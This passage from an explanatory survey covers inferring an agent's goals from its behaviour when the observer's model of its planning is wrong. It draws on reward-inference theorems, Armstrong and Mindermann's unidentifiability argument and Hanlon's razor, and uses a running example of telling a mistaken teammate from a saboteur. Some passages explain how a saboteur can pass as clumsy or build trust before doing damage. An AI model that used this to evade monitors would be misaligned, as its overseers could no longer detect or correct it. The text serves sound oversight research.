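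The result is the same for the crates that reduce the team's reward by 3 four steps later. Suppose the observer assumes that cooperative teammates look only three steps ahead, but this cooperative teammate foresees the loss and discounts it by half at each step. The observer expects the teammate to take 88% of the crates, and it takes 84%. The log-odds of hostility fall by an average of 0.22 per crate, so the observer correctly concludes that the teammate is cooperative.

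### When a bias reveals more than good planning

Chan and colleagues also found that a biased person can reveal more about their goals than a perfect planner, if the observer models the bias correctly. Suppose one option is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 3. A perfect planner always takes the valuable option, so its choices don't show whether that option is worth 1 or 3. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if it is worth 1 and 95% if it is worth 3. An observer that knows β can learn the value from how often the person errs.

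A driving simulation gave a similar result. A driver wanted to merge into a lane between two cars while keeping up its speed, and the observer had to work out which of four weights the driver put on speed. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, it merged in almost the same way whatever the weight, and the observer learned almost nothing (0.004 nats). When it planned only three steps ahead, it merged normally if speed mattered little, but left the road to overtake if speed mattered a lot. The observer then learned 0.70 nats, about as much as the answer to a yes-or-no question provides.

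In the random decision problems, every type of bias except prospect bias had a setting that made the reward easier to infer than perfect planning did. Many other settings made inference harder, and the benefit depends on knowing the bias precisely.

The benefit is also limited for an observer looking for saboteurs. In the noise example, the errors reveal how strongly a person wants something, but the observer at the chutes needs to know which outcome the teammate wants. A perfect planner that knows the chutes reveals this with its first load, and noise only means the observer takes longer to find out. Bias could help where good planning hides the goal. For example, a far-sighted saboteur might work well for months to gain trust, while a short-sighted one would take the first chance to do damage.

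### A bound that shrinks as the model improves

Chan and colleagues' results are averages over simulated examples. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, looked for a guarantee. They described the reward by a set of numbers, θ, and had the observer choose the θ that made the person's actions most probable under its model. Their main theorem is

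E[(distance between the inferred θ and the true θ)²] ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D is the KL divergence between the person's real behaviour and what the observer's model predicts for the true reward, averaged over the states the person visits. The constant c measures how sharply the fit gets worse as θ moves away from its best value. If c is above zero everywhere, the model is strongly log-concave and the theorem applies.

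The bound comes from comparing how well the true θ and the best-fitting θ fit the data. Fit is measured by average surprise, which is the average of −ln of the probability that the model gives to each action. With plenty of data, the surprise at the true θ exceeds the lowest surprise that any model could achieve by exactly D, so switching to the best-fitting θ can reduce the surprise by at most D. Strong log-concavity means that moving a given distance from the best-fitting θ raises the surprise by at least (c/2) × distance². So for the distance between the true θ and the best-fitting θ, (c/2) × distance² can't be more than D, which gives the bound.

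In the chute example, let θ be how much more the teammate values a right load than a left one, from −1 for hostile to 1 for cooperative. With an assumed β of 2, c is 0.42. A cooperative teammate that loads left 30% of the time has a D of 0.12 nats, so the bound allows an error of up to 0.74. The observer infers a θ of 0.42, an error of 0.58, and correctly concludes that the teammate prefers the right chute. The bound guarantees the correct sign for any cooperative teammate whose D is below 0.21 nats. For the teammate with a false map, D is 1.52 nats, so the bound allows any θ from −1 to 1, and the observer infers −1, the largest possible error.

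The guarantee also weakens quickly if the observer allows for stronger preferences. If θ could range from −5 to 5, 2/c would rise from about 5 to about 11,000. A teammate with a strong enough preference almost never errs, so large changes in θ hardly change its behaviour.

Strong log-concavity can also fail completely. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. A move up therefore fits both a low and a high θ, and a small change in the data could shift the observer's estimate of θ from one to the other.

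### Wrong dynamics, myopia and real pilots

Two corollaries apply the theorem to biases from the previous sections. If the person has a wrong model of what actions do, then

D ≤ 2 × |A| × R / (1 − γ)² × Δ,

where |A| is the number of actions, R is the largest reward and Δ is the largest total difference between the believed and real transition probabilities. If the person's discount factor is γ* and the observer assumes γ̃, then

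D ≤ 2 × |A| × R / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)) × |γ̃ − γ*|.

Both limits fall to zero as the error in the model does. In the first formula, halving the model error halves the limit on the squared reward error, which lowers the limit on the reward error by about 30%. The limits are also very loose. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the second formula allows a divergence of 500 nats, while 1.52 nats was enough to make a friend look exactly like an enemy in the chute example.

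Experiments gave more encouraging results than these constants suggest. In three grid worlds, a simulated person could head for a distant goal past lava or stop at a nearer, less valuable waypoint. The observer inferred the goal's value. Some simulated people underestimated how often they would slip, and others discounted future rewards too steeply. Both the divergence and the error in the inferred value grew with the bias, and small divergences led to small errors.

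The researchers found the same pattern in the game *Lunar Lander*, where the observer had to infer the position of the landing pad. The simulated pilots either misjudged the effect of their engines or had not finished learning to fly.

They also collected landings from ten people and trained a single policy, a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, to imitate them. The people tended not to allow properly for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. An observer that assumed near-optimal flying therefore misjudged where they were trying to land. The observer's estimate of the pad's position improved steadily as the researchers mixed more of the human policy into its model.

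This is useful evidence that errors can shrink smoothly with real human mistakes, but the test was favourable. Mixing in the human policy moved the observer's model straight towards the truth, whereas a researcher improving a model by guesswork might fix one bias and worsen another. The observer also had to infer only one number in each experiment.

### Tiny mismatches that cause large errors

Hong and colleagues also proved that even a tiny error in the assumed model can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. For any problem with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of observed actions, they could construct a person whose behaviour is as close as they like to the model but whose reward the observer gets badly wrong. The observed actions are also the ones with the highest probability density under that person's actual behaviour.

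Suppose a person chooses a number between 0 and 1. They actually prefer low numbers, but they greatly overestimate the value of a tiny interval near 1. The interval is so narrow that they rarely choose from it, so their behaviour is almost the same as the model predicts. If the observer's only data point falls in that interval, the observer will conclude that the person likes high numbers.

The theorem puts the squared error above half of its largest possible value, but in general this lower bound can be at most a quarter, because an estimate in the middle of a range is never more than half the range from the truth. Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely in practice, because the bias has to fall exactly on the observed actions. An observer that kept watching would almost always see the person choose from outside the interval.

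*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) poses a more serious challenge, because its results hold even when the observer has unlimited data. It defines a model as ε-robust to a type of teammate if every reward the observer could fit to that teammate's behaviour is within a distance ε of the true reward, whatever the true reward is. The model must also be this accurate when a teammate does behave as the model assumes, and it must be able to reproduce any behaviour that the type of teammate in question could show.

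They measure distance with a STARC metric, which compares how two reward functions rank policies. The ranking stays the same if reward moves from a later step to an earlier one, adjusted for discounting, or between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. To remove these differences, the metric takes the smallest version of each reward function that such changes can produce. It then scales both versions to length 1 and halves the straight-line distance between them.

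A distance of 0 means the two reward functions rank all policies the same way, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate describe reward functions 0.5 apart as nearly orthogonal, or unrelated. But by their formula, orthogonal reward functions are about 0.71 apart, and 0.5 is the distance between any reward function that ranks some policies above others and one that ranks them all equally.

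### Why β is harmless and the discount rate is not

An error in β does no harm by this measure, because it only rescales the inferred reward, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this holds in the Boltzmann model for any error in β, even one that varies with the reward. An error in β can still mislead an observer with a fixed list of rewards, like the one with three chutes.

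The same paper shows that no other mismatch is harmless if the observer needs the full ranking of policies to be exactly right. If the observer only needs to know which policies are best, the Boltzmann model also works for any teammate that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. This result doesn't cover friendly teammates with a false map or short foresight, because the action they take most often is a bad one.

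The 2024 theorems are much more negative about errors in the discount factor or the transition model. If the observer's version of either differs at all from the teammate's, it is impossible to guarantee that the inferred reward is within any distance smaller than 0.5 of the true one. This holds for optimal and Boltzmann-rational teammates and for many others. The discount theorem requires only that actions affect what happens next.

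Teammates with opposite goals can behave identically. Suppose taking a crate gives the team a reward of 95 now and a reward of −100 one step later. A cooperative teammate with a discount factor of 0.95 values this at 95 − 0.95 × 100 = 0, so it takes half the crates. A hostile teammate with the same discount factor has the opposite rewards, −95 and then +100. Their discounted total is also 0, so it takes half the crates too.

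Now suppose the observer uses a discount factor of 0.96. Judged with that discount factor, taking a crate is worth −1 to the cooperative teammate and +1 to the hostile one, so their goals are opposite and the distance between them is 1. The two teammates behave identically, so the observer must infer the same goal for both, and that goal must be at least 0.5 from one of theirs. Under its model, the observer infers that a teammate who takes half the crates doesn't care whether it takes them, which is exactly 0.5 from each. A discount factor of 0.951 would give the same distances, because the metric doesn't depend on the size of a reward.

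Errors in the assumed probabilities can cause the same problem. An action that gains 10 with probability 90% and otherwise loses 90 is worth 0 on average, but it is worth 1 if the probability of success is 91%. Skalse and Abate's own example is an agent on a grid that believes trying to move right is equally likely to take it straight or along either of two diagonals. The agent considers only the average reward of the three moves, so it behaves the same whether every move gives 1 or going straight gives −1 and each diagonal gives 2. If it actually always goes straight, the first reward favours moving right and the second penalises it.

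Skalse and Abate also prove that in every model in which behaviour changes continuously with reward, teammates with very different goals can behave almost identically. At β = 2, a cooperative teammate that values a right load at only 0.001 uses the left chute 49.95% of the time, and an enemy with an equally weak opposite preference uses it 50.05% of the time. Their goals are at distance 1, but an observer that judged by which chute the teammate used more would still be wrong about 16% of the time after a million loads. Excluding small rewards doesn't solve the problem, because adding a reward that has no effect on behaviour can make a weak preference look large.

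Even a correct model doesn't help if the observer later applies the inferred reward in new conditions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that behaviour seen under one discount factor always fits two rewards that are at distance 1 under a different discount factor. The same holds for any change in the transition model. An observer that learned everything it could from a teammate's behaviour in one building might therefore be unable to tell what the teammate wants in another.

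### Why the results seem to conflict

Hong and colleagues' bound goes to zero as the error in the discount factor goes to zero, while Skalse and Abate's distance stays at 0.5 or more. Both can be true because the results rest on different assumptions.

| Result | Rewards considered | Average or worst case | Measure of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | A fixed set of candidates | Average | Log loss |
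| Hong and colleagues, linear bound | A few numbers that behaviour identifies | Average over data sets | Squared distance |
| Hong and colleagues, instability theorem | A few numbers, with continuous actions | Worst case | Squared distance |
| Skalse and Abate | Normally any reward for any transition | Worst case | STARC distance |

The most important difference is in which rewards the observer considers. In the last crate example, doubling or reversing both amounts doesn't affect a teammate with a discount factor of 0.95. The fit stays the same as the reward changes, so c is zero and Hong and colleagues' bound doesn't apply. Their assumption excludes the kind of reward that Skalse and Abate use in their proof. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a unique best-fitting reward is a strong assumption, and they treat ambiguity as a separate problem.

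Restricting the possible rewards can also weaken the negative results. For example, if the observer knows that only one transition carries any reward, a wrong discount factor no longer changes which policies are best. Skalse and Abate point out that, under their definition, a single bad pair of rewards can rule out a guarantee, even if the observer would be nearly right about most others. A suitable restriction could exclude such pairs, but it must not exclude the true reward.

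The size of the error also depends on which distance is used. In Hong and colleagues' measure, rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for a right load are close even though they express opposite goals, and rewards of 1 and 100 are far apart even though they express the same goal. The STARC distance is better suited to judging intent, but it does not distinguish a trivial dislike of the team from a deep hatred.

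The experiments make the optimistic results plausible for simple tasks with a few unknown numbers. If the observer can infer any reward, there is no general reason to expect a small error in its model of the teammate to cause only a small error in the inferred reward.

### Limiting the mistakes without modelling them

A recent extension by Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, does not assume any pattern of errors. It requires only an upper limit on how far each person falls short of the best possible reward. The observer keeps every reward function under which all the people stay within their limits. Adding another person can shrink this set but not enlarge it.

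Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees about the rewards that remain. The first is that if some mixture of the people's behaviour is close to optimal and their limits are small, the truly best behaviour is nearly optimal under every remaining reward. The second requires the people's behaviour to be varied enough to rule out each seriously wrong reward, and their limits to be close to their real shortfalls, but nobody has to be close to optimal. The researchers also construct cases in which a maximum-entropy method with a separate β for each person keeps a fixed error, however small an error the first guarantee allows for their own method.

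With this approach, the observer doesn't need to know the direction of a teammate's mistakes, but the conclusions depend heavily on the limits. At the chutes, a teammate that loads left 88% of the time falls short by 0.88 per load if it is cooperative and by 0.12 if it is hostile. With a limit of 0.2, the observer would reject cooperation and wrongly judge a cooperative teammate with a false map to be hostile. With a limit of 0.9, the observer couldn't rule out either explanation. The method also assumes that everyone is pursuing the same reward, so a saboteur in the group could lead the observer to discard the true reward.

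### Choosing only between cooperative and hostile

None of these theorems directly concerns an observer that considers only two hypotheses. Such an observer doesn't have to recover a whole reward function, and its hypotheses may leave out the half-hearted and indifferent teammates that cause much of the difficulty. But it can't make a small error, because its only possible mistake is to choose the opposite goal.

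In the long run, the observer comes to favour the hypothesis with the smaller KL divergence from the teammate's behaviour. This gives the observer a safety margin. If a friend's behaviour is close enough to the cooperative prediction, the hostile prediction can't be closer, whatever causes the mismatch. The table shows the margin in each of the earlier examples, with β = 2 assumed throughout.

| Example | Safety margin | Cooperative teammate | Divergence from the cooperative prediction | Long-run verdict |
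|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two chutes | 0.43 nats | Clumsy, true β of 0.5 | 0.22 nats | Cooperative |
| Two chutes | 0.43 nats | Has a false map | 1.52 nats | Hostile |
| Three chutes | 0.22 nats | Clumsy, true β of 0.3 | 0.35 nats | Hostile |
| Crates costing 3 after four steps | 1.33 nats | Looks three steps ahead | 3.18 nats | Hostile |

A friendly teammate whose divergence exceeds the margin isn't always misjudged. With three chutes, a perfect teammate that sends every load to the team's depot has a divergence of 0.24 nats, slightly more than the margin. The observer still judges it cooperative, because its behaviour is further from hostile than the observer predicted.

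The margin protects the observer from small errors in predicted behaviour, but a small error in the discount factor can cause a large error in predicted behaviour. In the original crate example, the observer gives the later cost its full weight, and a cooperative teammate can have any discount factor above 0.76 without being misjudged in the long run. Crates that give 95 now and cost 100 a step later allow a much smaller error. An observer that assumes a discount factor of 0.96 expects a cooperative teammate to take 12% of them. If the teammate's discount factor is actually 0.95, it takes half, and the observer's log-odds wander as they did for the coin-tosser. If it is 0.94, the teammate takes 88%, exactly the share the observer expects an enemy to take, and after about three crates the observer judges it more likely to be hostile than not.

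This happens faster when the stakes are larger. If each crate gave 9.5 and took away 10, the same friend would take 55% of them, and the observer would need about 230 crates to reach the same wrong conclusion. Large gains and losses that almost cancel are therefore the most misleading evidence. By the observer's own standard, taking one of the larger crates is a net loss of only 1 for the team, but taking three is enough to make a friend look like a saboteur.

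Before judging a teammate, an observer can check for this by recalculating what a cooperative teammate would do under every plausible discount factor and every plausible belief about what the actions do. If a cooperative teammate would leave the crate under some of these assumptions but take it under others, then taking the crate is poor evidence of hostility.

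## Whether behaviour alone can separate a mistaken friend from a competent enemy

An observer that reconsiders a teammate's actions under every plausible planner has to decide which planners are plausible. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that it can't learn this from behaviour, however much it sees. Their observer knows the environment perfectly and knows what the agent would do in every situation, but it still can't tell how the agent's goals lead to its actions.

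### Reversing the planner and the reward

In this argument, a planner is whatever turns a reward function into a policy, so it includes the agent's beliefs, foresight, biases and slips. The argument has four premises:

1. An agent's policy is the result of applying its planner to its reward function.
2. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy.
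3. Reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the policy unchanged.
4. A preference for simpler explanations does not favour the true planner and reward function over the reversed ones.

If all four hold, an observer that knows the whole policy and prefers simple explanations still can't work out what the agent wants. It needs a further assumption about the planner or the reward function, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. They compare this with David Hume's claim that we can't derive what ought to be from facts about what is.

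Every reward function fits the observed policy, because a planner could ignore the reward function and always produce that policy. So whatever someone trying to help the agent does, there is some reward function under which their regret is at least half of the largest regret possible.

The reversal takes one line. Let p(R) be the policy that planner p produces from reward function R. Define the reversed planner −p as the one that treats every reward as its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

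(−p)(−R) = p(R).

The cooperative teammate that mistakes each chute for the other is an everyday example. Subtracting 0.5 from every value makes the friend's and the enemy's goals exact opposites without affecting Boltzmann-rational choices. The friend then values a right load at 0.5 and a left load at −0.5, and the enemy values them the other way round. An enemy with a correct map gives the left chute a Q-value of 0.5. The mistaken friend does too, because it thinks the left chute leads to the depot. With only two chutes, swapping them on the planner's map has the same effect as changing the sign of every reward.

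| Planner | Value of right load | Value of left load | P(left) | What the teammate is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct map, β = 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.881 | Hostile |
| Reversed map, β = 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.881 | Cooperative but mistaken |
| Correct map, β = −2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.881 | Cooperative but self-defeating |
| Ignores rewards, loads left 88% of the time | Any | Any | 0.881 | Could be anything |

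With more options, a mistaken friend can behave differently from an enemy whose goal is the reverse of the friend's. Suppose there are three chutes, leading to the team's depot, the rival's depot and a waste heap. A friend that confuses the two depots sends 79% of its loads to the rival and 11% to the waste heap. An enemy that only wants to keep supplies away from the team's depot doesn't care where else they go, so it sends 47% to the rival and 47% to the waste heap. The observer can tell these two apart, but can't tell the mistaken friend from an enemy that wants to supply the rival as much as the friend wants to supply the team.

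### Why simplicity does not break the tie

When two explanations fit equally well, scientists often use Occam's razor and choose the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Adding two minus signs to a program for a planner and reward function gives a program for the reversed pair, so the two programs have nearly the same length.

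A small difference in length could still matter, because a simplicity prior typically halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit. If the reversed pair needed ten more bits, it would start out about 1,000 times less probable. But which pair is longer depends on the programming language. The observer would need a reason to prefer one language, and that reason would itself be a normative assumption. At the chutes, the mistaken friend and the competent enemy each differ from an ordinary friend in one respect, so neither is obviously simpler.

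Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that simplicity favours some absurd explanations of an agent's behaviour over the sensible one. For example, the agent might want nothing and act from fixed habit, or want only to do exactly what it does. Stating either explanation requires little more than describing the agent's policy. They argue that a sensible explanation of human behaviour is much more complex because it must specify every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to account for why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

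This part of the argument is weaker and is offered as a conjecture. The examples show that the sensible explanation is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than the shortest description of the behaviour. If people's behaviour comes from goals and imperfect planning, the shortest description may specify those goals and that planning. The absurd explanations would then be slightly longer than the sensible one. The reversed pair is a problem either way, because it is about as simple as the sensible pair.

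### What new situations can settle

A friend with a false map can behave like a competent enemy only until someone corrects the map. A policy specifies what the teammate would do in every situation, including after the observer has told it which chute feeds the depot. An ordinary mistaken friend would then switch to the right chute, while an enemy would not. To keep matching the enemy, the friend would need a reversed planner, which would make it respond the wrong way to every correction it ever received.

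An observer can resolve some ambiguities by watching the teammate in a new situation. A message can distinguish hostility from a false map, and reconnecting the depot can distinguish hostility from a preference for the nearer chute. But no new situation can distinguish an enemy from a friend whose planner works backwards everywhere.

The observer can discount the backwards friend only by giving it a low prior. Suppose it keeps the earlier priors of 1% for hostility and 10% for a false map, and assigns a prior of 1 in 100,000 to a backwards planner. If the teammate understands the message and keeps loading left, the probability of a false map soon becomes negligible, and hostility is 1,000 times as likely as a backwards planner. The remaining doubt of 0.1% never goes away, but few observers would worry about it.

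Behaviour can't justify giving backwards planners a low prior. Evolution can't justify it either, because natural selection acts on what animals do, and an animal that wanted to starve but always did the opposite of what it wanted would eat as well as any other. Almost everyone rejects this description of the animal, which supports Armstrong and Mindermann's view that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. Their theorem is correct, but these shared assumptions make it less of a problem than it seems. The practical difficulty comes from planners that make ordinary mistakes, because an observer can't give such planners a negligible prior.

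Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the point with a hand of poker. Alice holds such strong cards that Bob can beat her only with one particular pair, but Bob has been betting confidently. She matches his bet. She may want his money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and be convinced by his confidence that he will. Both explanations fit her bet, though they give her opposite goals and opposite beliefs about who will win. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest watching what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards, which corresponds to telling the teammate about the chutes. Another way is to examine her decision procedure, although the observer must then know what its parts represent.

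In an example with ten states and two actions, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* counts 10 numbers in a policy and 211 in the discount factor, rewards and beliefs behind it. Observers often know something about the planner or the goal, which leaves fewer unknowns. Professional tennis players presumably want to win, for example, so economists could infer their beliefs about how the direction of a serve affects their chances, if they restrict the form those beliefs can take. Economists more often assume the beliefs and infer the rewards. They commonly assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which from the start rules out mistaken beliefs such as a false map.

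Watching an agent in several settings helps under similar conditions. The survey reports a proof by Cao and colleagues that an observer can identify the rewards, up to a constant, from behaviour in two environments if actions have sufficiently different effects in them. The observer needs to know how the agent plans and what it believes about each environment. Even knowing the type of planner may not be enough to identify what is best for the agent. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, show that an observer generally can't learn enough about a hyperbolic discounter's rewards from its behaviour to identify the policy that would be best for it.

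What a teammate says is limited evidence of its intent. A teammate that says "I thought the left chute was ours" might be a mistaken friend, but a competent enemy would say the same. A teammate chooses its words as it chooses its other actions, so the observer must assume something about its honesty to interpret them. Telling the teammate which chute is the right one reveals more, because an enemy that still wants to look like a friend then has to start supplying the depot.

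In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) found that watching an agent may not be enough to predict what it will do in new conditions, even if the agent is competent and the observer knows its goal. They assume that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where the observer watches it. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments to get as many good outcomes as possible. Two causal models of the disease agree on how well each treatment works, but they disagree about what would happen if every patient also took a drug that fixes their blood pressure. One model predicts good outcomes for 20% of patients with the first treatment and 80% with the second. The other predicts 80% with the first and 40% with the second. The AI's past behaviour doesn't show which model it uses, so the observer can't predict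 which treatment it would choose.

In other cases the observer can rule out some actions, and Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when this is possible. They also prove that behaviour alone can't reveal how much harm an agent believes its decisions cause. This makes intent much harder to judge, because a mistaken friend and an enemy may differ precisely in whether they expect the harm.

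### Learning the planner from data

An observer that doesn't know how a teammate plans might learn this from examples. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this with a neural network in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They knew from Armstrong and Mindermann's result that they had to assume something, so they always assumed that the demonstrator plans the same way in similar environments. This doesn't rule out a reversed planner, which can be just as consistent, so they added one of two further assumptions.

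In one version, the researchers assumed that the observer knows the demonstrator's rewards in some tasks. They trained the network on those tasks to learn the demonstrator's planner, then used that planner to infer the rewards in the other tasks. In the other version, they assumed that the demonstrator is close to optimal. They first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the learned planner and the reward estimates together to fit the real demonstrations.

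The tests used random 14 × 14 grids, each with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. The first version used 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations to learn the planner. The simulated demonstrators either were unbiased or had one of five biases: naive hyperbolic discounting, sophisticated hyperbolic discounting, myopia, or overconfidence or underconfidence, which made them misjudge the risk of slipping. Each type also had a noisy variant. The researchers planned optimally for the inferred rewards and measured how much of the maximum true reward the resulting plan earned. In each table cell, the first figure is for the demonstrator without noise and the second is for the noisy one.

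| Demonstrator | Network assumes optimal | Network assumes Boltzmann | Network learns from known rewards | Network learns both together | Exact planner assumes near-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 87% / 9% | 74% / 91% | 87% / 91% | 89% / 91% | 98% / 9% |
| Naive discounter | 86% / 53% | 74% / 77% | 91% / 99% | 88% / 76% | 96% / 48% |
| Sophisticated discounter | 88% / 52% | 77% / 75% | 92% / 99% | 88% / 77% | 97% / 48% |
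| Myopic | 83% / 78% | 77% / 91% | 81% / 96% | 83% / 92% | 88% / 83% |
| Overconfident | 88% / 7% | 71% / 84% | 82% / 79% | 87% / 86% | 98% / 9% |
| Underconfident | 88% / 87% | 75% / 91% | 87% / 91% | 89% / 92% | 99% / 92% |
| Average of all 12 | 67% | 80% | 90% | 86% | 72% |

Learning the demonstrator's planner worked better on average than assuming one. The gains came mostly from noisy demonstrators, especially the noisy hyperbolic discounters. For demonstrators without noise, learning the planner from known rewards did no better on average than assuming optimal behaviour. Shah and colleagues suggest that a demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is, even by a poor route, and that in these grids the observer needed to know little else.

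The researchers attributed the modest gains to the network being only an approximate planner. With an unbiased demonstrator, an exact planner earned 98% of the maximum, about ten points more than the networks. For every demonstrator without noise, the exact planner with a slightly wrong assumption beat the network that had learned the bias. With noise, the exact planner often failed badly, so the researchers' conclusion that the loss from approximation outweighs the benefit of learning doesn't hold for all the results. An exact planner that allowed for noise might have done well throughout, but the comparison didn't include one.

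Without the initial training on optimal behaviour, the network that learned planner and rewards together earned only 3% of the maximum reward. Yet it correctly predicted 72% of the unbiased demonstrator's moves in new grids, compared with 64% for the version with that training. Its combination of planner and rewards predicted behaviour better but was almost useless for working out what the demonstrator wanted, much as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

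An observer that assumes near-optimal behaviour will conclude that the friend with the false map is hostile, because that friend usually makes the worst choice available. Tasks with known rewards could reveal the false map, provided that the teammate sincerely pursues those rewards. Shah and colleagues used only simulated demonstrators, none of which worked steadily against its own goal.

### Hanlon's razor as the missing assumption

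People judging one another often use a different assumption, known as Hanlon's razor: "Never attribute to malice that which is adequately explained by stupidity." In *Hanlon's Razor*, Ballantyne and Ditto (2021) examine whether this is good advice. They interpret stupidity broadly, to include missing information, lapses of attention and circumstances that mislead someone who reasons well, so it covers the friend with the false map. They also count selfishness and prejudice as malice, along with a wish to do harm. On their reading, the razor applies only when both explanations are plausible, and it creates a presumption against malice that further evidence can overturn.

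In the case of the chutes, a false map explains a run of left loads exactly as well as hostility does, so an observer who took the razor literally would never accuse anyone on that evidence. The razor is more useful as a claim about priors, meaning that the observer should consider mistakes more likely than malice before looking at the behaviour.

Ballantyne and Ditto consider two defences of the razor. One is that it makes judgements more accurate, because people are too quick to see bad motives. They cite research by Reeder and colleagues, in which people tended to attribute self-interest to their opponents in moral and political disputes, and those most involved in an issue did so more strongly. They also cite Waytz and colleagues, who found that people think their own group acts more from love than hate, and think the opposite of other groups.

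Their main doubt is whether mistakes are more common than malice. In a dispute, one side may be right. Some wrongdoing is plainly malicious, and some is both malicious and foolish, as when Richard Nixon's aides broke into the office of a whistleblower's psychiatrist. They add that warning people about a bias is often not enough to correct it.

These examples show that the razor has exceptions, but a presumption can be reasonable despite exceptions. The razor could also improve accuracy even where malice is common. If 60% of harmful acts were malicious and people thought 90% were, attributing slightly more of them to stupidity would bring people's estimates closer to the truth. Defending the razor this way requires evidence that people overestimate malice in the relevant setting and that using the razor corrects the error by about the right amount.

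The other defence of the razor is that it makes people more charitable, which helps them cooperate even when the charitable view is false. Ballantyne and Ditto doubt that this always works. Someone who values intelligence above character may find "stupid" the worse insult. Ignorance can look blameworthy when the facts are easy to find. Weighing several possible motives can make an observer more suspicious and less friendly. Charity also leaves people open to exploitation by enemies who pretend to be incompetent.

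Hanlon's razor also depends on the observer being able to think of the mistake. Ballantyne and Ditto describe a "method blind spot", in which people don't know how someone else formed their beliefs. An observer in this position looks for an innocent explanation, finds none and wrongly concludes that the other person is malicious. An observer whose hypotheses don't include the possibility that a teammate has a false map makes the same error. Ballantyne and Ditto recommend talking to the other person.

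### Whether people assume the worst motive

Ballantyne and Ditto cite experiments from Walmsley and O'Madagain's *The worst-motive fallacy* (2020) as evidence that people overestimate malice. Each participant read a story about someone with a good and a bad reason for the same plan. In one, a politician wants to hire an unemployed engineer, partly to help him and partly to have him send her opponent's supporters the wrong voting date. He refuses to send the messages. She can then either give him ordinary work or hire a hacker to mislead the voters. Participants predicted her choice, said what they would do themselves, and rated each motive from −10 to 10.

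In the first experiment, with 323 participants and four stories, people tended to expect the choice that served the motive they rated as worse. They also expected the character to behave worse than they would themselves. In the second experiment, a preregistered replication that added eight new stories, the tendency to expect the worse motive to win did not appear across all twelve stories. It appeared again in the original four but not in the new ones. People did again expect the character to behave worse than they would themselves.

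Walmsley and O'Madagain point out that people generally expected characters to act on the more extreme motive. In the new stories the good motives were more extreme than the bad ones, which could have hidden the effect. This explanation is plausible, but they came up with it after seeing the results. The second experiment also excluded 41% of the responses, mostly because people failed attention checks or took part more than once, leaving 967.

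The participants' predictions may not have been mistaken. A fictional politician has no real main motive for them to get wrong, and they might reasonably expect someone who has already planned to deceive voters to go through with it. Both options described deliberate behaviour, so the study didn't offer stupidity as an explanation. It is therefore weak evidence that people mistake incompetence for malice. The experiments described earlier, on how children judge accidental harm, are more relevant to that question.

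Even a real bias towards suspicion might be useful. Walmsley and O'Madagain suggest that it could have evolved because trusting a malicious partner was more harmful than missing a chance to cooperate. That would explain why people act cautiously, but it wouldn't make their beliefs about motives more accurate.

### When base rates support the razor

When a mistake and malice predict the same behaviour, Hanlon's razor, which favours the mistake, is more likely to be correct than not if mistaken teammates outnumber hostile ones among those who behave that way. Under the earlier priors, 100 of every 1,000 teammates have the false map and 10 are hostile, so about 91% of those who steadily load left are mistaken. The observer could estimate such numbers from past cases in which other evidence, such as records of what each teammate had been told, showed whether the teammate was mistaken or hostile.

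The ratio of mistaken to hostile teammates can change quickly. If somebody announces which chute is correct, and this corrects all but 5 of the 100 mistaken teammates, hostile teammates now outnumber mistaken ones by two to one. The razor is then wrong about most of those who keep loading left, and a rate measured before the announcement would be badly out of date.

The razor also becomes less reliable when causing harm requires precision. Suppose there are ten wrong chutes and only one supplies the rival. If the 100 mistaken friends are spread evenly among the ten, 10 of them will supply the rival, as will all 10 enemies. Mistaken friends are still ten times as common as enemies, but an enemy is ten times as likely to choose that chute. A teammate that supplies the rival is therefore equally likely to be either, even though a mistake would adequately explain its behaviour.

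Even a correct base rate isn't enough to decide what to do. Ballantyne and Ditto describe Hanlon's razor as accepting more missed malice in return for fewer false accusations, and object that it ignores which error matters more in a given case. If the odds were ten to one in favour of a mistake, expelling the teammate would still do less harm on average if keeping an enemy were more than ten times as harmful as losing a friend. They conclude that people should try to get better at telling malice from stupidity, which no fixed preference for one explanation can achieve.

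## How a forgiving model lets a saboteur pass as clumsy

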